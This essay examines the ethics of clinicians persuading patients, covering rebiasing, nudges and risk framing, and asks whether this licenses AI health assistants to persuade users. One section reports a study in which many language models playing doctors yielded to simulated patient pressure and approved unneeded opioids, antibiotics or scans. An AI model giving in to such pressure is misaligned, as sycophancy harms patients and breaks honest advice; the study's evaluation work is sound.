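# Clinician persuasion of patients as a precedent for AI persuasion for the user's own good

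## Persuasion, consent and the argument from the clinic

Clinician persuasion is the attempt by a doctor, nurse or other health professional to change a patient's decision about care by giving reasons, which the patient is free to weigh and reject. It is beneficent persuasion when the clinician means it to serve the patient's own interests and goals. Medical ethicists and lawyers have argued for decades over when clinicians may do this and how far they may go. The dispute now also bears on AI health assistants, which are conversational AI systems that give health information or advice directly to patients or the public. If a doctor may persuade a patient for the patient's own good, perhaps an AI health assistant may do the same with its user.

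*Paternalistic persuasion* (Fleisje, 2023) summarises a video-recorded conversation between a doctor and a man who needed an operation for a kidney stone at a Norwegian hospital. The doctor recommended a spinal block, an injection that numbs the lower body. The man wanted general anaesthesia because he dreaded the needle and being awake during surgery. The conversation was one of ten with a reluctant patient among roughly 200 recorded encounters.

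If the doctor had only informed him, she would have set out the risks and benefits of each anaesthetic as neutrally as she could, without giving her opinion. She made a recommendation when she said that the spinal block was preferable. When he hesitated, she tried to persuade him by saying that the block was the usual choice, that he could have sedatives so he wouldn't be awake, and that staff could manage the pain before the needle went in. Manipulation is influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion, such as lying, withholding information or exploiting a bias. She would have manipulated him if she had pretended that general anaesthesia was unavailable. Threatening to leave his kidney stone untreated unless he agreed would have been coercion, which is controlling a choice by force or a credible threat of harm.

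In the actual conversation, the man asked again about general anaesthesia, and the doctor replied that it would take so much medication that he would stop breathing, "which is actually scary in itself". The man consented to the spinal block but was still hesitant.

### From informing to coercing

Faden and Beauchamp set out the standard ordering of these influences in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), placing them on a continuum according to how much each one controls the person. Coercion, which they define as an intentional threat that the person cannot resist, is the most controlling. Persuasion is the least controlling, and in it the person comes to believe something through reason and freely accepts the belief as her own. Manipulation covers the wide range between the two, which includes lies and slanted information but also incentives, flattery and, in Beauchamp's later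 work with James Childress, a particular tone of voice.

As Blumenthal-Barby (2012) reports in *Between Reason and Coercion*, Faden and Beauchamp thought some manipulation in that middle region was compatible with autonomous action, depending on how easily the person can resist it and how much it damages her understanding. Blumenthal-Barby thinks their category of manipulation is too broad, because it would include a professor offering students extra credit for attending a lecture, which few people would call manipulation. She also thinks the test of resistibility misses the cases that worry people most, because people can't try to resist a cue they never notice.

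Her remedy is to replace "manipulation" with a more neutral label, "nonargumentative influence", which she divides into two kinds. One kind bypasses reasoning, as when a clinician frames a risk in a certain way or sets up a default (the option that takes effect if the person does nothing). The other works against reasoning, through social pressure or by stirring up feelings and desires, and the person often knows it is happening. She denies that the label settles whether an influence is ethical. One has to ask whether it blocks or burdens options, whether the person is aware of it and of how it works, how they feel or would feel about it, and what they could reasonably expect from someone in that relationship.

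Andrew Oxman and colleagues, writing in 2022 about public health messages, divided the mild end of the scale into informing, recommending and persuading, in order of increasing control. Kaldjian (2025), in *Should We Sometimes Try to Change a Patient's Mind?*, applies the same sequence to doctors. Kaldjian says persuasion begins only after the clinician has given information and a recommendation, when she reasons with the patient to bring his thinking closer to her view of what is good for his health. Kaldjian accepts that persuasion is sometimes appropriate but rules out manipulation and coercion.

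Fleisje adds a further step, which she calls convincing. In one of her cases, a woman with colorectal cancer had to choose between two equally effective drugs. She feared numbness in her arms and legs, a side effect of the drug her doctor favoured. The doctor explained how a gradual start could prevent severe numbness and warned that the other drug could cause serious diarrhoea, a particular danger given her history. The woman then said that the doctor's choice felt best. The doctor had convinced her, because she had changed her preference in light of reasons. Fleisje reserves the word "persuading" for cases like that of the man with the kidney stone, who gave in without changing his preference.

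The difference is partly a matter of wording. Fleisje uses "convincing" for what Faden and Beauchamp call persuasion, which is also how persuasion was defined at the outset. She uses "persuading" for something closer to pressure, where the doctor wins consent by persistence or authority while the patient still wants something else. The three-part scheme would have to class this as manipulation, along with lying. That seems harsh on a doctor who listened to the man's fears and offered real reasons, and it supports Blumenthal-Barby's complaint that the category is too broad.

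The distinction matters in practice because Fleisje thinks only this kind of pressure is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides someone's preferences to benefit or protect him. She sees two wrongs in it. The doctor dismisses what the patient cares about, and the patient may undergo a treatment he does not want, in this case a needle in the spine. She concludes only that doctors should not do it lightly, not that they should never do it. She also concedes that doctors cannot know for certain which of the two they have achieved. Even the woman with cancer explained her choice partly by her doctor's "competence and experience", which sounds more like deference than agreement with an argument.

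Authors disagree more deeply about emotion. Faden and Beauchamp define persuasion as an appeal to reason rather than emotion, which makes an appeal to fear a form of manipulation, but *Autonomy, Beneficence, and Persuasion* describes persuasion as working on belief or desire. Fleisje points out that reason and emotion are hard to separate, since the cancer doctor's rational arguments may have worked by removing a fear. Blumenthal-Barby also grants that feelings need not lead a person away from what her reasoning recommends. A workable test is whether the feeling fits the facts. A patient at high risk of a stroke has reason to be afraid, and a doctor who makes the danger vivid may help him see it. The remark about stopping breathing is more doubtful, because anaesthetists routinely support breathing, and a patient who does not hear this is left with a fear out of proportion to the risk.

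Much of the influence in ordinary care doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Hertzberg, Heggestad and Magelssen (2023), in *Blurred lines*, followed home-care staff in three Norwegian municipalities for nine months. When patients refused washing, food or medication, staff relied on what they called "lirke og lure" (sweet-talking and coaxing), using humour, kindness, distraction and sometimes a reward. Staff went further with one man, whose flat had no hot water or toilet and was so dirty that they struggled to keep his wounds clean. They told him they would stop providing care unless he accepted help with housekeeping. They had a professional reason for the ultimatum, but from his point of view it was a threat to withdraw care he needed.

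### Capacity, consent and shared decisions

The ethics of influence depends first on whether the patient can make the decision. Capacity is the ability to understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to one's own situation, reason about the options and express a choice. Kaldjian describes a sliding threshold for capacity, an idea that dates to work by psychiatrists in the 1970s. Clinicians ask for less evidence of capacity when a patient agrees with a sensible recommendation, and for more when a patient refuses a treatment whose benefits clearly outweigh its risks. They may therefore not check the capacity of a patient who agrees too readily.

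The British Medical Association, in guidance quoted by Kaldjian, says that a competent adult has the right to refuse without giving a reason, and that any reasons given need not be sound or rational. It also tells doctors to explore a refusal of hospital admission in case the patient has been pressured or has misunderstood something, and notes that patients sometimes change their minds after better information, support and encouragement. This leaves room for doctors to try to persuade patients while respecting their right to refuse.

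Informed consent is a voluntary decision by a patient with capacity who has been told the material facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists the same elements. Which facts are material is both a legal and an ethical question. The UK Supreme Court set the legal test for British doctors in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* in 2015. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish between informed consent as an autonomous authorisation, where the patient really does decide, and as effective consent, which satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. The man with the kidney stone plainly gave effective consent, but he may not have given an autonomous authorisation.

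Shared decision-making goes beyond consent. The clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and the patient's values, and each influences the other. It matters most for preference-sensitive decisions, where there is more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on the patient's values. One example is the choice between two equally effective cancer drugs with different side effects. Whether to stay in hospital during a heart attack is a much weaker example, since few people's values favour leaving.

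Medical students seem to distinguish persuading patients from informing or advising them. In the survey reported in *Medical Students’ Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Persuasion of Patients by Physicians*, nearly all the students agreed that a doctor should inform patients (97.5%) and make recommendations (95.8%), but only 55.7% thought that a doctor should try to persuade a patient who declines a recommendation. Support for persuasion rose to 64.1% when a patient with a heart attack wanted to leave hospital, and fell below half when the recommendation was to go for walks or to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

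How much a doctor should influence a patient also depends on one's view of their relationship. In 1992 Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best and presents the information that will get the patient to agree. An informative doctor supplies facts, leaves values to the patient and carries out the patient's choice. An interpretive doctor helps patients work out what they value. A deliberative doctor also discusses which health-related values are worth pursuing and may argue for some of them, but without coercion. The Emanuels favoured the deliberative model. With the kidney-stone patient, an informative doctor would have explained both anaesthetics and accepted his answer. A deliberative doctor would also have accepted it, but only after arguing that safety deserved more weight than a short spell of fear.

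### The argument from precedent

AI health assistants now take part in many such decisions. They include general chatbots and dedicated products such as ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey in which 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information each month, up from 17% two years earlier. In a Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days. A chatbot's answers can therefore change a medical decision without a clinician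 present, though none of these figures shows that a chatbot set out to persuade anyone.

The case for letting such systems persuade on purpose borrows its authority from medicine. It runs as follows.

1. Clinicians may influence patients for the patients' own good, under certain conditions.
2. AI health assistants can meet those conditions.
3. Therefore AI health assistants may influence their users for the users' own good, under the same conditions.

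The first premise is contested. Kaldjian, following the ethicist Raanan Gillon, argues that doctors' duty to do good gives them a duty to try to persuade, and Faden and Beauchamp think that a doctor who fails to try can deserve blame. Fleisje is warier, and close to half of the surveyed students did not endorse persuasion as a general rule. The premise is also easily stretched to permit much more than giving reasons. A 2010 proposal, for example, would have doctors use patients' known biases for the patients' benefit. Clinicians coax, frame and press every day, but that does not make these practices right, and they cannot justify similar persuasion by a chatbot unless they are justified in the clinic.

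Whether the second premise holds is partly a matter of evidence and may depend on the kind of influence. The conclusion also requires that the conditions capture everything that makes the clinician's influence acceptable. Blumenthal-Barby's stress on relationships gives a reason to doubt this. A patient who consults a surgeon expects advice and probably some argument, while a person who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may expect neither. The surgeon's influence may be acceptable partly because of her role and the duties that come with it, which conditions covering only her words would leave out.

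The conditions below therefore cover the persuader as well as the message. They draw on the authors above and on clinicians' legal and professional duties, and each is written as a question to ask about any case.

- Is the influence truthful? A false statement fails, and so does a true one that leaves out what the patient would need in order to judge it.
- Does it serve the patient's own goals? Kaldjian asks clinicians to learn the patient's perspective and to give reasons tied to goals. Longer life may not be the goal that matters most to him.
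- Is the evidence clear? Oxman and colleagues think persuasion easier to justify the more certain the benefit, the greater the risk of choosing otherwise and the larger the effect on other people.
- Is the influence open? The patient should be able to tell that someone is trying to change his mind, and by what means.
- Can the patient refuse without loss? Loss includes care, money or goodwill that he would otherwise have kept.
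- Is the persuader free of self-interest? Doctors owe patients duties of a fiduciary kind, that is, duties to act in another person's interest rather than one's own. A fee for each operation strains such a duty, and so might a company's wish to keep its users talking.
- Does someone answer for it? A patient can take a complaint about a clinician to an employer, a licensing body or a court. With an AI health assistant, the candidates are the company that built it and any hospital or insurer that offers it to patients.

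## The case for doctors as beneficent persuaders

In *Beneficent Persuasion*, Swindell, McGuire and Halpern (2010) proposed that doctors use the psychology of decision-making to "rebias" patients toward choices that serve their own long-term goals. They point out that people who want long lives smoke and skip cancer screening, and that a patient with operable lung cancer may refuse surgery because she believes it would spread the disease. They accept the assumption behind shared decision-making that patients know best what they value, but deny that patients therefore reliably choose what promotes those values.

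### Biases and ways to offset them

Their diagnosis comes from behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices depart from rational ones. People judge a risk by the examples that come to mind most easily (the availability heuristic), so a parent may refuse a vaccine after one news report about a child who developed autism after vaccination. People also tend to prefer a harm from doing nothing to an equal or smaller harm from acting (omission bias). A patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, may refuse the blood thinner warfarin because it might cause bleeding in the brain, although without it she runs a greater risk of a stroke from a clot. People also misjudge how they will feel later (impact bias). A man may put off a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, because he expects to be miserable, although patients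 who have had one rate their quality of life as no different from before.

The colostomy example is weaker than the others. In the 2006 study that Swindell and colleagues cite for it, former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. The former patients may have misremembered, or the current ones may have adapted to something that really was worse. A doctor who tells the man that his forecast is mistaken has to decide which group's ratings to rely on.

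To offset such biases, doctors can make a neglected risk vivid. Swindell and colleagues suggest showing smokers patients on ventilators in intensive care, or playing waiting-room videos of children who suffered because they were unvaccinated. Doctors can ask a smoker to imagine the regret she would feel, toward herself and her children, if she developed lung cancer. They can direct a newly disabled patient's attention to how well he has adapted to earlier challenges and to his remaining capacities for happiness. Swindell and colleagues also suggest booking screening tests by default, quoting relative rather than absolute risk reductions for mammography, and naming a treatment's benefits first, then its side effects, then the benefits again.

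Only some of these techniques persuade by giving reasons. Refocusing reminds the disabled patient of facts he has overlooked and can weigh for himself. But repeating the benefits gives him nothing new to weigh, and works only if he best remembers what he heard first and last.

### When a doctor may rebias

Swindell and colleagues would let a doctor rebias a patient only when one option best serves the patient's goals. They expect few objections when that option is, say, medication for high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Their more detailed example is a pregnant 30-year-old doctor who decided, after much research, against amniocentesis, a test for chromosomal abnormalities that has its own risks. She changed her mind after seeing one affected infant in a hospital waiting room. They would have her clinician point out the many healthy children around her whose mothers never had the test.

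This is an odd example to use as a clear case. The woman learns no more about her own risk from the healthy children in a waiting room than she did from the affected infant, and a doctor could simply go back over the figures that led to her first decision. Whether to test a pregnancy also depends on what a woman would do with the result, so her values matter as much as the odds.

Doctors should not push either way, however, when they are in equipoise, meaning that they are uncertain which option is better, or when the decision depends on competing values, as in ending a pregnancy. They should instead explain the bias that may be affecting the patient's judgment. Swindell and colleagues describe a dialysis patient who has lost a leg and been left by her partner, and who wants to stop treatment because she thinks she will never recover from the loss. Her clinician should tell her that people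 tend to overestimate how long and how intensely they will suffer after something bad happens. This isn't neutral, because it favours staying on dialysis, but it is a reason she can consider and reject.

Ambiguous cases lie in between. A woman with advanced pulmonary arterial hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) and heart failure wants to try pills. Her clinician thinks a continuous infusion through a permanent catheter gives her the best chance of meaningful survival. Swindell and colleagues say the clinician should first find out what she wants from treatment, then explain how focusing on short-term inconvenience may be working against that goal, and consider negotiating an alternative such as a trial period on the infusion. If she still refuses, "some clinicians may choose" to rebias her by setting out the consequences starkly, perhaps with pictures. They neither recommend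 nor forbid this. This lack of guidance matters because they concede that clear-cut cases may be rare and that the best decision is usually ambiguous.

The scheme depends on the doctor's motives. Swindell and colleagues say that doctors must never use these techniques for personal, financial or religious ends, and that the patient, not the doctor, sets the patient's goals. Their only safeguard against misuse is the trust that patients already place in doctors to honour their fiduciary duties, which courts and licensing bodies can enforce. Users would not automatically have the same trust in a company that built these techniques into a chatbot.

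### Is influence inescapable?

Swindell and colleagues call the view that all persuasion is unethical "untenable", because doctors cannot avoid influencing patients. A surgeon discussing breast cancer has to mention one option first, removing the lump or removing the breast, and the order may affect the patient's choice. Other writers make the same point about nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that shift choices without removing any. Shlomo Cohen, in *Nudging and informed consent* (2013), argued that legitimate nudges could ease the old conflict between doing patients good and respecting their autonomy, though he conceded that nudging can also improperly exploit cognitive weaknesses. In a commentary on Cohen, Thom Brooks went further, arguing that nudges are inescapable and that the only question is how to use them better.

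In *The Meta‐Nudge*, Gelfand (2016) replied that doctors can avoid many of the nudges that these writers call unavoidable. Two examples from a later essay of his support this. In one, a surgeon wears scrubs rather than a white coat because scrubs make patients more likely to consent. She has to wear something, but she does not have to choose it for its effect on consent. In the other, a surgeon quotes an 85% success rate and leaves out the 15% failure rate, though she could easily give both.

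Nudging is common. In *Ethical Considerations if Doctors Persuade Patients*, Kusterbeck (2025) reports that Aliza Olive and colleagues found nudges in 63 of 70 transcribed meetings between doctors and families in a paediatric intensive care unit. Most often, the doctors emphasised the benefits of following their recommendation. The other seven meetings contained no nudges, which suggests that nudging is more a habit than a necessity. Even if doctors cannot avoid some influence, such as naming one operation first, that does not justify persuasion they can avoid, such as taking a smoker to look at patients on ventilators.

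### Does it strengthen autonomy?

Swindell and colleagues put more weight on a second argument, that rebiasing often gives a patient a more rounded view of the decision and that leaving her alone with a bad choice "merely pays lip service" to autonomy. This is convincing for the woman who refuses warfarin, because comparing the danger of bleeding with the danger of a clot leaves her better placed to decide, whichever option she chooses. The argument is much less convincing when the technique changes a patient's choice without improving her understanding.

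Some critics think a nudged patient's consent is not valid. Gelfand's *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* summarises two of them. Eric Chwang compares a nudged patient to one who consents in ignorance. William Simkulet argues that nudging is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth, and that a doctor who nudges has not made the truthful disclosure that consent requires.

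In his reply, Gelfand defends some outright lies. He imagines a doctor whose patient doesn't grasp how serious his cancer is. She tells him that he will probably live only three months with chemotherapy and about one month without it. Once she has his attention, she admits that she exaggerated and gives the real figures, six to eight months with chemotherapy and three or four without. He then chooses chemotherapy, and Gelfand considers his consent valid. But the example supports Gelfand's view because the doctor corrects the lie before the patient decides. Swindell and colleagues ask for no such correction, and the smoker who has seen the ventilators does not then hear how likely that outcome is.

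### Paternalism and the limits of argument

Philosophers have usually thought that giving someone reasons cannot be paternalistic. Fleisje traces this view to Seana Shiffrin, who holds that a person offering reasons respects the other's ability to reason. George Tsai thinks offering reasons can be paternalistic when the person offering them distrusts the other's judgement, conveys that distrust, and deprives the other of a chance to think the matter through alone. Fleisje doubts that this account fits doctors, because they know more medicine than their patients, who often need help reasoning about it. Tsai's account fits rebiasing better, since a doctor rebiases a patient because she distrusts the patient's reasoning.

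Swindell and colleagues could answer that they steer the patient only toward his own goals. Fleisje calls it soft paternalism when a doctor overrides a stated preference because he believes it does not reflect what the patient really wants. But patients often have several goals. The woman with pulmonary hypertension may want both a longer life and no catheter, and a doctor who decides which is her real goal is ranking her values for her.

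Shaw and Elger (2013), in *Evidence-Based Persuasion*, take a narrower position that rules out most of these techniques. They hold that doctors must always try to remove a patient's biases and may usually recommend a course of action and argue for it with evidence. They consider it normally wrong to create a new bias, but accept it in rare cases. A doctor would therefore have to tell the worried parent that the news report described an isolated case. Frightening videos in the waiting room would need a special justification, because they counter one unrepresentative example with another.

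In *Using Argumentation Theory to Identify the Challenges of Shared Decision-Making*, Zanini and Rubinelli (2012) judge disagreements between doctor and patient against the "critical discussion", an ideal exchange in which both sides test each other's arguments on their merits. Doctors can fall short of this standard without lying, for example by using a fallacy without noticing, or knowingly but without deceit. The standard would rule out much of what Swindell and colleagues recommend, but it would be hard to meet for a frightened patient who has had ten minutes to learn the medicine. Shaw and Elger's position seems more workable than Zanini and Rubinelli's.

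### What patients and clinicians think

Schoenborn, Hannum and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 older women in and around Baltimore for *Older women's perspectives on the ethics of persuasion in doctor-patient communication*. They asked whether doctors should try to persuade patients, using the examples of stopping mammograms and moving out of one's home after several falls. Some women supported persuasion because it might benefit the patient's health, while others thought the decision belonged to the patient whatever the benefit. The women were more accepting of persuasion when the harm was severe and likely.

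The women also preferred some techniques to others. They viewed facts and stories about other patients more favourably than emotional appeals, and Schoenborn told Kusterbeck that they did not accept guilt trips or scare tactics. They might welcome some techniques on the 2010 list, such as a story about another patient, but a visit to the ventilators looks like a scare tactic, and asking a mother to imagine her regret toward her children comes close to a guilt trip. The women suggested other approaches, such as involving relatives or offering an option besides accepting or refusing the recommendation. Twenty women from one city can't show how common these views are, but their responses do show that some patients who accept the aim of persuasion still object to how it is done.

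Some clinicians are less troubled by persuading patients. A nurse quoted in *Nurses' perceptions of patient involvement in shared decision-making in cardiovascular care* described doctors who persuade patients for their own good as having "good paternalism". In *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs*, 23 Chinese doctors said they usually turned such requests down. They preferred giving striking examples of other patients' drug reactions over citing statistics, and a few admitted they sometimes exaggerated.

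For the 2025 survey of medical students, researchers emailed 525 students at the University of Iowa in 2024, and 237 (45%) completed the questionnaire. A small majority endorsed persuasion as a general rule, but 70.0% agreed that it is appropriate because it promotes good and prevents harm, while 16.9% agreed that it is inappropriate because it disrespects autonomy. Most (70.5%) expected to feel a responsibility to persuade patients once they became doctors. Men supported persuasion in general more often than women (65% against 51%), but year of study made no significant difference. Most students (81.0%) had seen a doctor persuade patients well, and 44.7% had seen one try to influence a patient without making it clear that they were doing so.

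*Medical Students’ Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Persuasion of Patients by Physicians* offers limited support for the 2010 proposal. The school's ethics course teaches a rationale for sometimes persuading patients, and Kaldjian, who defends that position, is one of the researchers. The questionnaire also defined persuasion much as Kaldjian does, as reasoning with the patient, so students who endorsed it were not endorsing frightening patients or exploiting their biases.

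### Can a chatbot hold to the right option?

The proposal permits a doctor to persuade only when she can tell which option serves the patient, and she must then keep to that judgement while the patient argues back. The communication scholar Laura Brown notes in the University of Texas at Austin's *Think Tank Deep Dive* that patients try to persuade clinicians too. Chatbots have a known weakness here called sycophancy, a tendency to follow what the user wants rather than an objective standard. One suspected cause is training on human ratings, which can reward pleasing answers over correct ones.

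*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models in simulated emergency-care consultations. Each model played a doctor, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played a patient who wanted something that guidelines advise against: opioids for a recent back strain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a migraine-like headache without warning signs. The patient pressed the request for ten exchanges using one of five tactics: fear, anecdotes, persistence, treating the matter as already settled, or citing supposed studies. Each model went through every combination of request and tactic five times, for 75 conversations per model and 1,425 in all. Three models then judged by majority vote whether the doctor had agreed to the request. Two physicians independently rated 95 conversations, and their verdicts matched the panel's almost perfectly.

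The models agreed to the unneeded care in about 36% of conversations, but they differed enormously, as these examples show.

| Model playing the doctor | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32% | 52% | 47% |
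| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 19 models | 27% | 38% | 44% | 36% |

GPT-5 never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but agreed to about half of the CT scans. Peng and colleagues suspect that models resist better when the harm is immediate and widely discussed, as with opioids, than when it is delayed and diffuse, as with needless scans. Newer models did not consistently do better. Success rates varied little by tactic, from 35% to 39%, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more.

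The researchers gave each model the relevant guideline, so these results show only whether the models held to the right option. Fleisje declines to set criteria for acceptable persuasion partly because doctors may not manage to apply them while attending to a reluctant patient. Putting the criteria in a chatbot's instructions may not solve that problem, since 17 of the 19 models gave way at least once with the guideline in their instructions. However, those instructions only told the models to "consider" guidelines, and they described patient satisfaction as important, though to be balanced against sound advice. Firmer wording might have made the models give way less often.

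No human doctors faced the same simulated patients, so the test cannot show whether chatbots give in more often than doctors do. It also covered only models available in October 2025, and companies have since released newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never gave in, so models can hold firm under this kind of pressure, at least when the patient is simulated.

Firmness is good only when the right option is clear, as it was in all three scenarios. With the pulmonary hypertension patient, Swindell and colleagues would have the doctor ask about her goals and negotiate a trial period. A model that only repeated the case for the infusion would fail her. Peng and colleagues did not test whether models could explore a patient's goals and negotiate in this way, or directly measure how well the models communicated.

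## Framing the risks of lung-cancer treatment

Framing is the easiest technique in the 2010 proposal for a doctor to use. It means presenting the same facts in different words or numbers, which can change what a patient chooses. A doctor already has to describe a treatment's risks, so she need only pick the description that favours the option she prefers. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, measured how much framing could affect the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer.

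### The 1982 experiment

McNeil and colleagues asked 238 outpatients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of 100 would survive each treatment, and others read how many would die. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reprints both versions, including the figures below, which do not describe treatment today.

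| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery kills one patient in ten during treatment, and survival is still higher with radiation after a year. But after five years, 12 more of every 100 patients are alive with surgery than with radiation.

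Surgery was the choice of 75% of the people who read the survival figures and 58% of those who read the mortality figures. The rest chose radiation. Both groups had the same information, since if 90 of 100 patients survive, 10 die. The physicians shifted in the same direction as the patients and students, so medical training did not prevent the shift.

The researchers also hid the names of the treatments from some participants. People were more likely to choose surgery when they knew which option it was. They were also more likely to choose it when they read life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at each stage, perhaps because an average doesn't show the early deaths.

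The effect of the name suggests that people have beliefs about surgery that go beyond the figures. In *Cure me even if it kills me*, a study of hypothetical cancer diagnoses, 27% of participants turned down a beneficial medication, but only 10% turned down surgery with identical outcomes. When the treatment lowered their overall chance of survival, 65% still wanted it if it was surgery, compared with 38% if it was medication. A doctor cannot avoid this influence, because she has to tell the patient what the treatment is, but she can easily quote more than just the survival figures.

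McNeil and colleagues hoped that doctors and patients who knew about these framing effects could reduce bias. Under the 2010 proposal, doctors would instead use them. That would be easier to defend if surgery were clearly the right choice. But McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) had interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to a risk of immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival data, radiation appeared to be the better treatment for several of the patients. The right choice therefore depended on the patient's preferences, and a surgeon who quoted only survival figures might have steered some patients away from the treatment that suited them.

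### Why the wording matters

In the classic experiments on framing, people avoid risks when they read about gains and take them when they read about losses. In the lung-cancer experiment, by contrast, survival figures made people more willing to accept surgery, the option with the immediate risk. McNeil and colleagues explained this by saying that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors.

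Macchi and Zulato suspect instead that people misunderstand the mortality figures. In the mortality version, 10 of 100 surgical patients die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. The 32 include the first 10, but a reader who expects each number to count only new deaths may add them up and get 108 deaths among 100 patients, compared with 101 for radiation. Readers are unlikely to make this mistake with the survival version, because the 34 people alive after five years are obviously among the 68 who were alive after one.

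They first repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan. When the students saw the survival figures, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% when they saw the mortality figures. The effect was strong even among students of medicine and statistics. Several participants doubted the numbers. One added them up, noticed that the totals exceeded 100, and chose radiation anyway because its total was lower.

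In a second experiment, with 180 students, Macchi and Zulato compared the original wording with a version that counted only new deaths: 10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. The original wording again produced a large gap, with 64.4% choosing surgery after reading survival figures and 22.2% after reading mortality figures. With the new wording, the shares were 73.3% and 71.1%. A third experiment gave 430 people mortality figures only. Of those who read the original wording, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% of those who read the new wording. About half of those who read the original thought its numbers were wrong, compared with 11.4% for the new version.

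This is good evidence that the original wording confused people in Milan, but confusion does not fully explain the 1982 result. Most of the original participants chose surgery even after reading the mortality figures, so they were probably less confused than the Italian students. Only 45 students saw each version of the new wording, too few to rule out a true gap as large as the original 17 points. Of two other studies that counted deaths separately for each period, one found a framing effect and the other did not.

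The words themselves may also matter. In *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985) told 424 people the chances of surviving, the chances of dying, or both. They traced the bias mainly to whether the description contained the word "survive", although the effect was in the opposite direction from what they had expected. People responded much the same way on a computer terminal as on paper.

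The effect also does not hold across medical communication in general. Elie Akl and colleagues pooled experiments on positive and negative wording for a 2011 Cochrane review and found little or no consistent effect on how persuasive health messages were. A doctor therefore cannot safely assume that survival figures will move a patient toward the option she favours. If Macchi and Zulato are right, she may instead leave him with a false belief about how many people die, even though every number she gave was true.

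### One benefit, three numbers

A patient can work out the mortality rate from the survival rate, and vice versa, but some ways of stating a benefit leave out information the patient cannot recover. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that over ten years breast cancer kills 5 of every 1,000 women who do not have mammograms and 4 of every 1,000 who do. A doctor could state the benefit in three ways.

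| Format | Arithmetic | What the patient hears |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | (5 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.20 | Screening cuts your risk of dying of breast cancer by 20%. |
| Absolute risk reduction | 5/1,000 − 4/1,000 = 0.001 | Screening cuts your risk by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.5% to 0.4%. |
| Number needed to screen | 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 | For every 1,000 women who have screening, one avoids dying of breast cancer. |

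All three statements are true. But the relative reduction would still be 20% if screening cut deaths from 50 to 40 in 1,000. The absolute reduction would then be ten times as large, and only 100 women would need screening to prevent one death. A woman who hears only "20%" cannot tell which situation she is in.

The best evidence on how people respond to these formats comes from a second Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues, also published in 2011, which pooled 35 studies of health professionals and consumers. People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but found relative reductions more persuasive, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They understood the number needed to treat (the equivalent of the number needed to screen) less well than either, and understood frequencies, such as 4 in 1,000, better than percentages. None of the studies measured behaviour,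 so the review shows an effect only on opinions and stated choices.

*Beneficent Persuasion* recommends that doctors use this difference to make a test's benefit look large when they want the patient to have it and small when they do not. They would quote the relative reduction to women for whom mammography is indicated. To a healthy patient without risk factors who wants a full-body CT scan "just to be sure", they would quote the absolute reduction or draw attention to risks such as false positives.

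Swindell and colleagues could reply that mammography serves the woman's goal of a long life, while the scan probably does not serve the healthy patient's. That may justify different recommendations, but it does not justify presenting the numbers differently. If a patient needs the absolute figure to see how little a CT scan offers him, a woman needs it to see what a mammogram offers her. She also needs to know about mammography's false positives. If 100 of every 1,000 screened women had a false alarm (another round number), she would have to weigh one death prevented against 100 false alarms and the further tests that follow, and women would differ on whether to accept that.

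### Persuasion or manipulation?

Patients cannot weigh a relative risk reduction without knowing the original risk. A doctor who omits the original risk out of habit misleads her patient but does not manipulate him. If she omits it because she knows the larger, relative figure will be more persuasive, she is manipulating him, even if she means well.

Quoting only survival figures is less serious than leaving out a risk altogether, which can be unlawful, because the patient can work out the death rate from them. But a doctor who chooses survival figures for their effect is counting on the patient not to do so, and is still trying to change his choice by something other than a reason.

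The best defence of selective framing is that it can cancel another bias. A patient may be so frightened by the word "die" that he ignores surgery's better odds after five years, and survival figures might calm him enough to consider them. But the lung-cancer experiment shows only that some people choose surgery when they read one set of figures and radiation when they read the other. It does not show what they would choose without any frame. A doctor who says that a patient really prefers surgery needs other evidence, such as his saying that he wants to see a grandchild grow up and will accept a risk now to do so. If she has that evidence, she can give it as her reason for recommending surgery.

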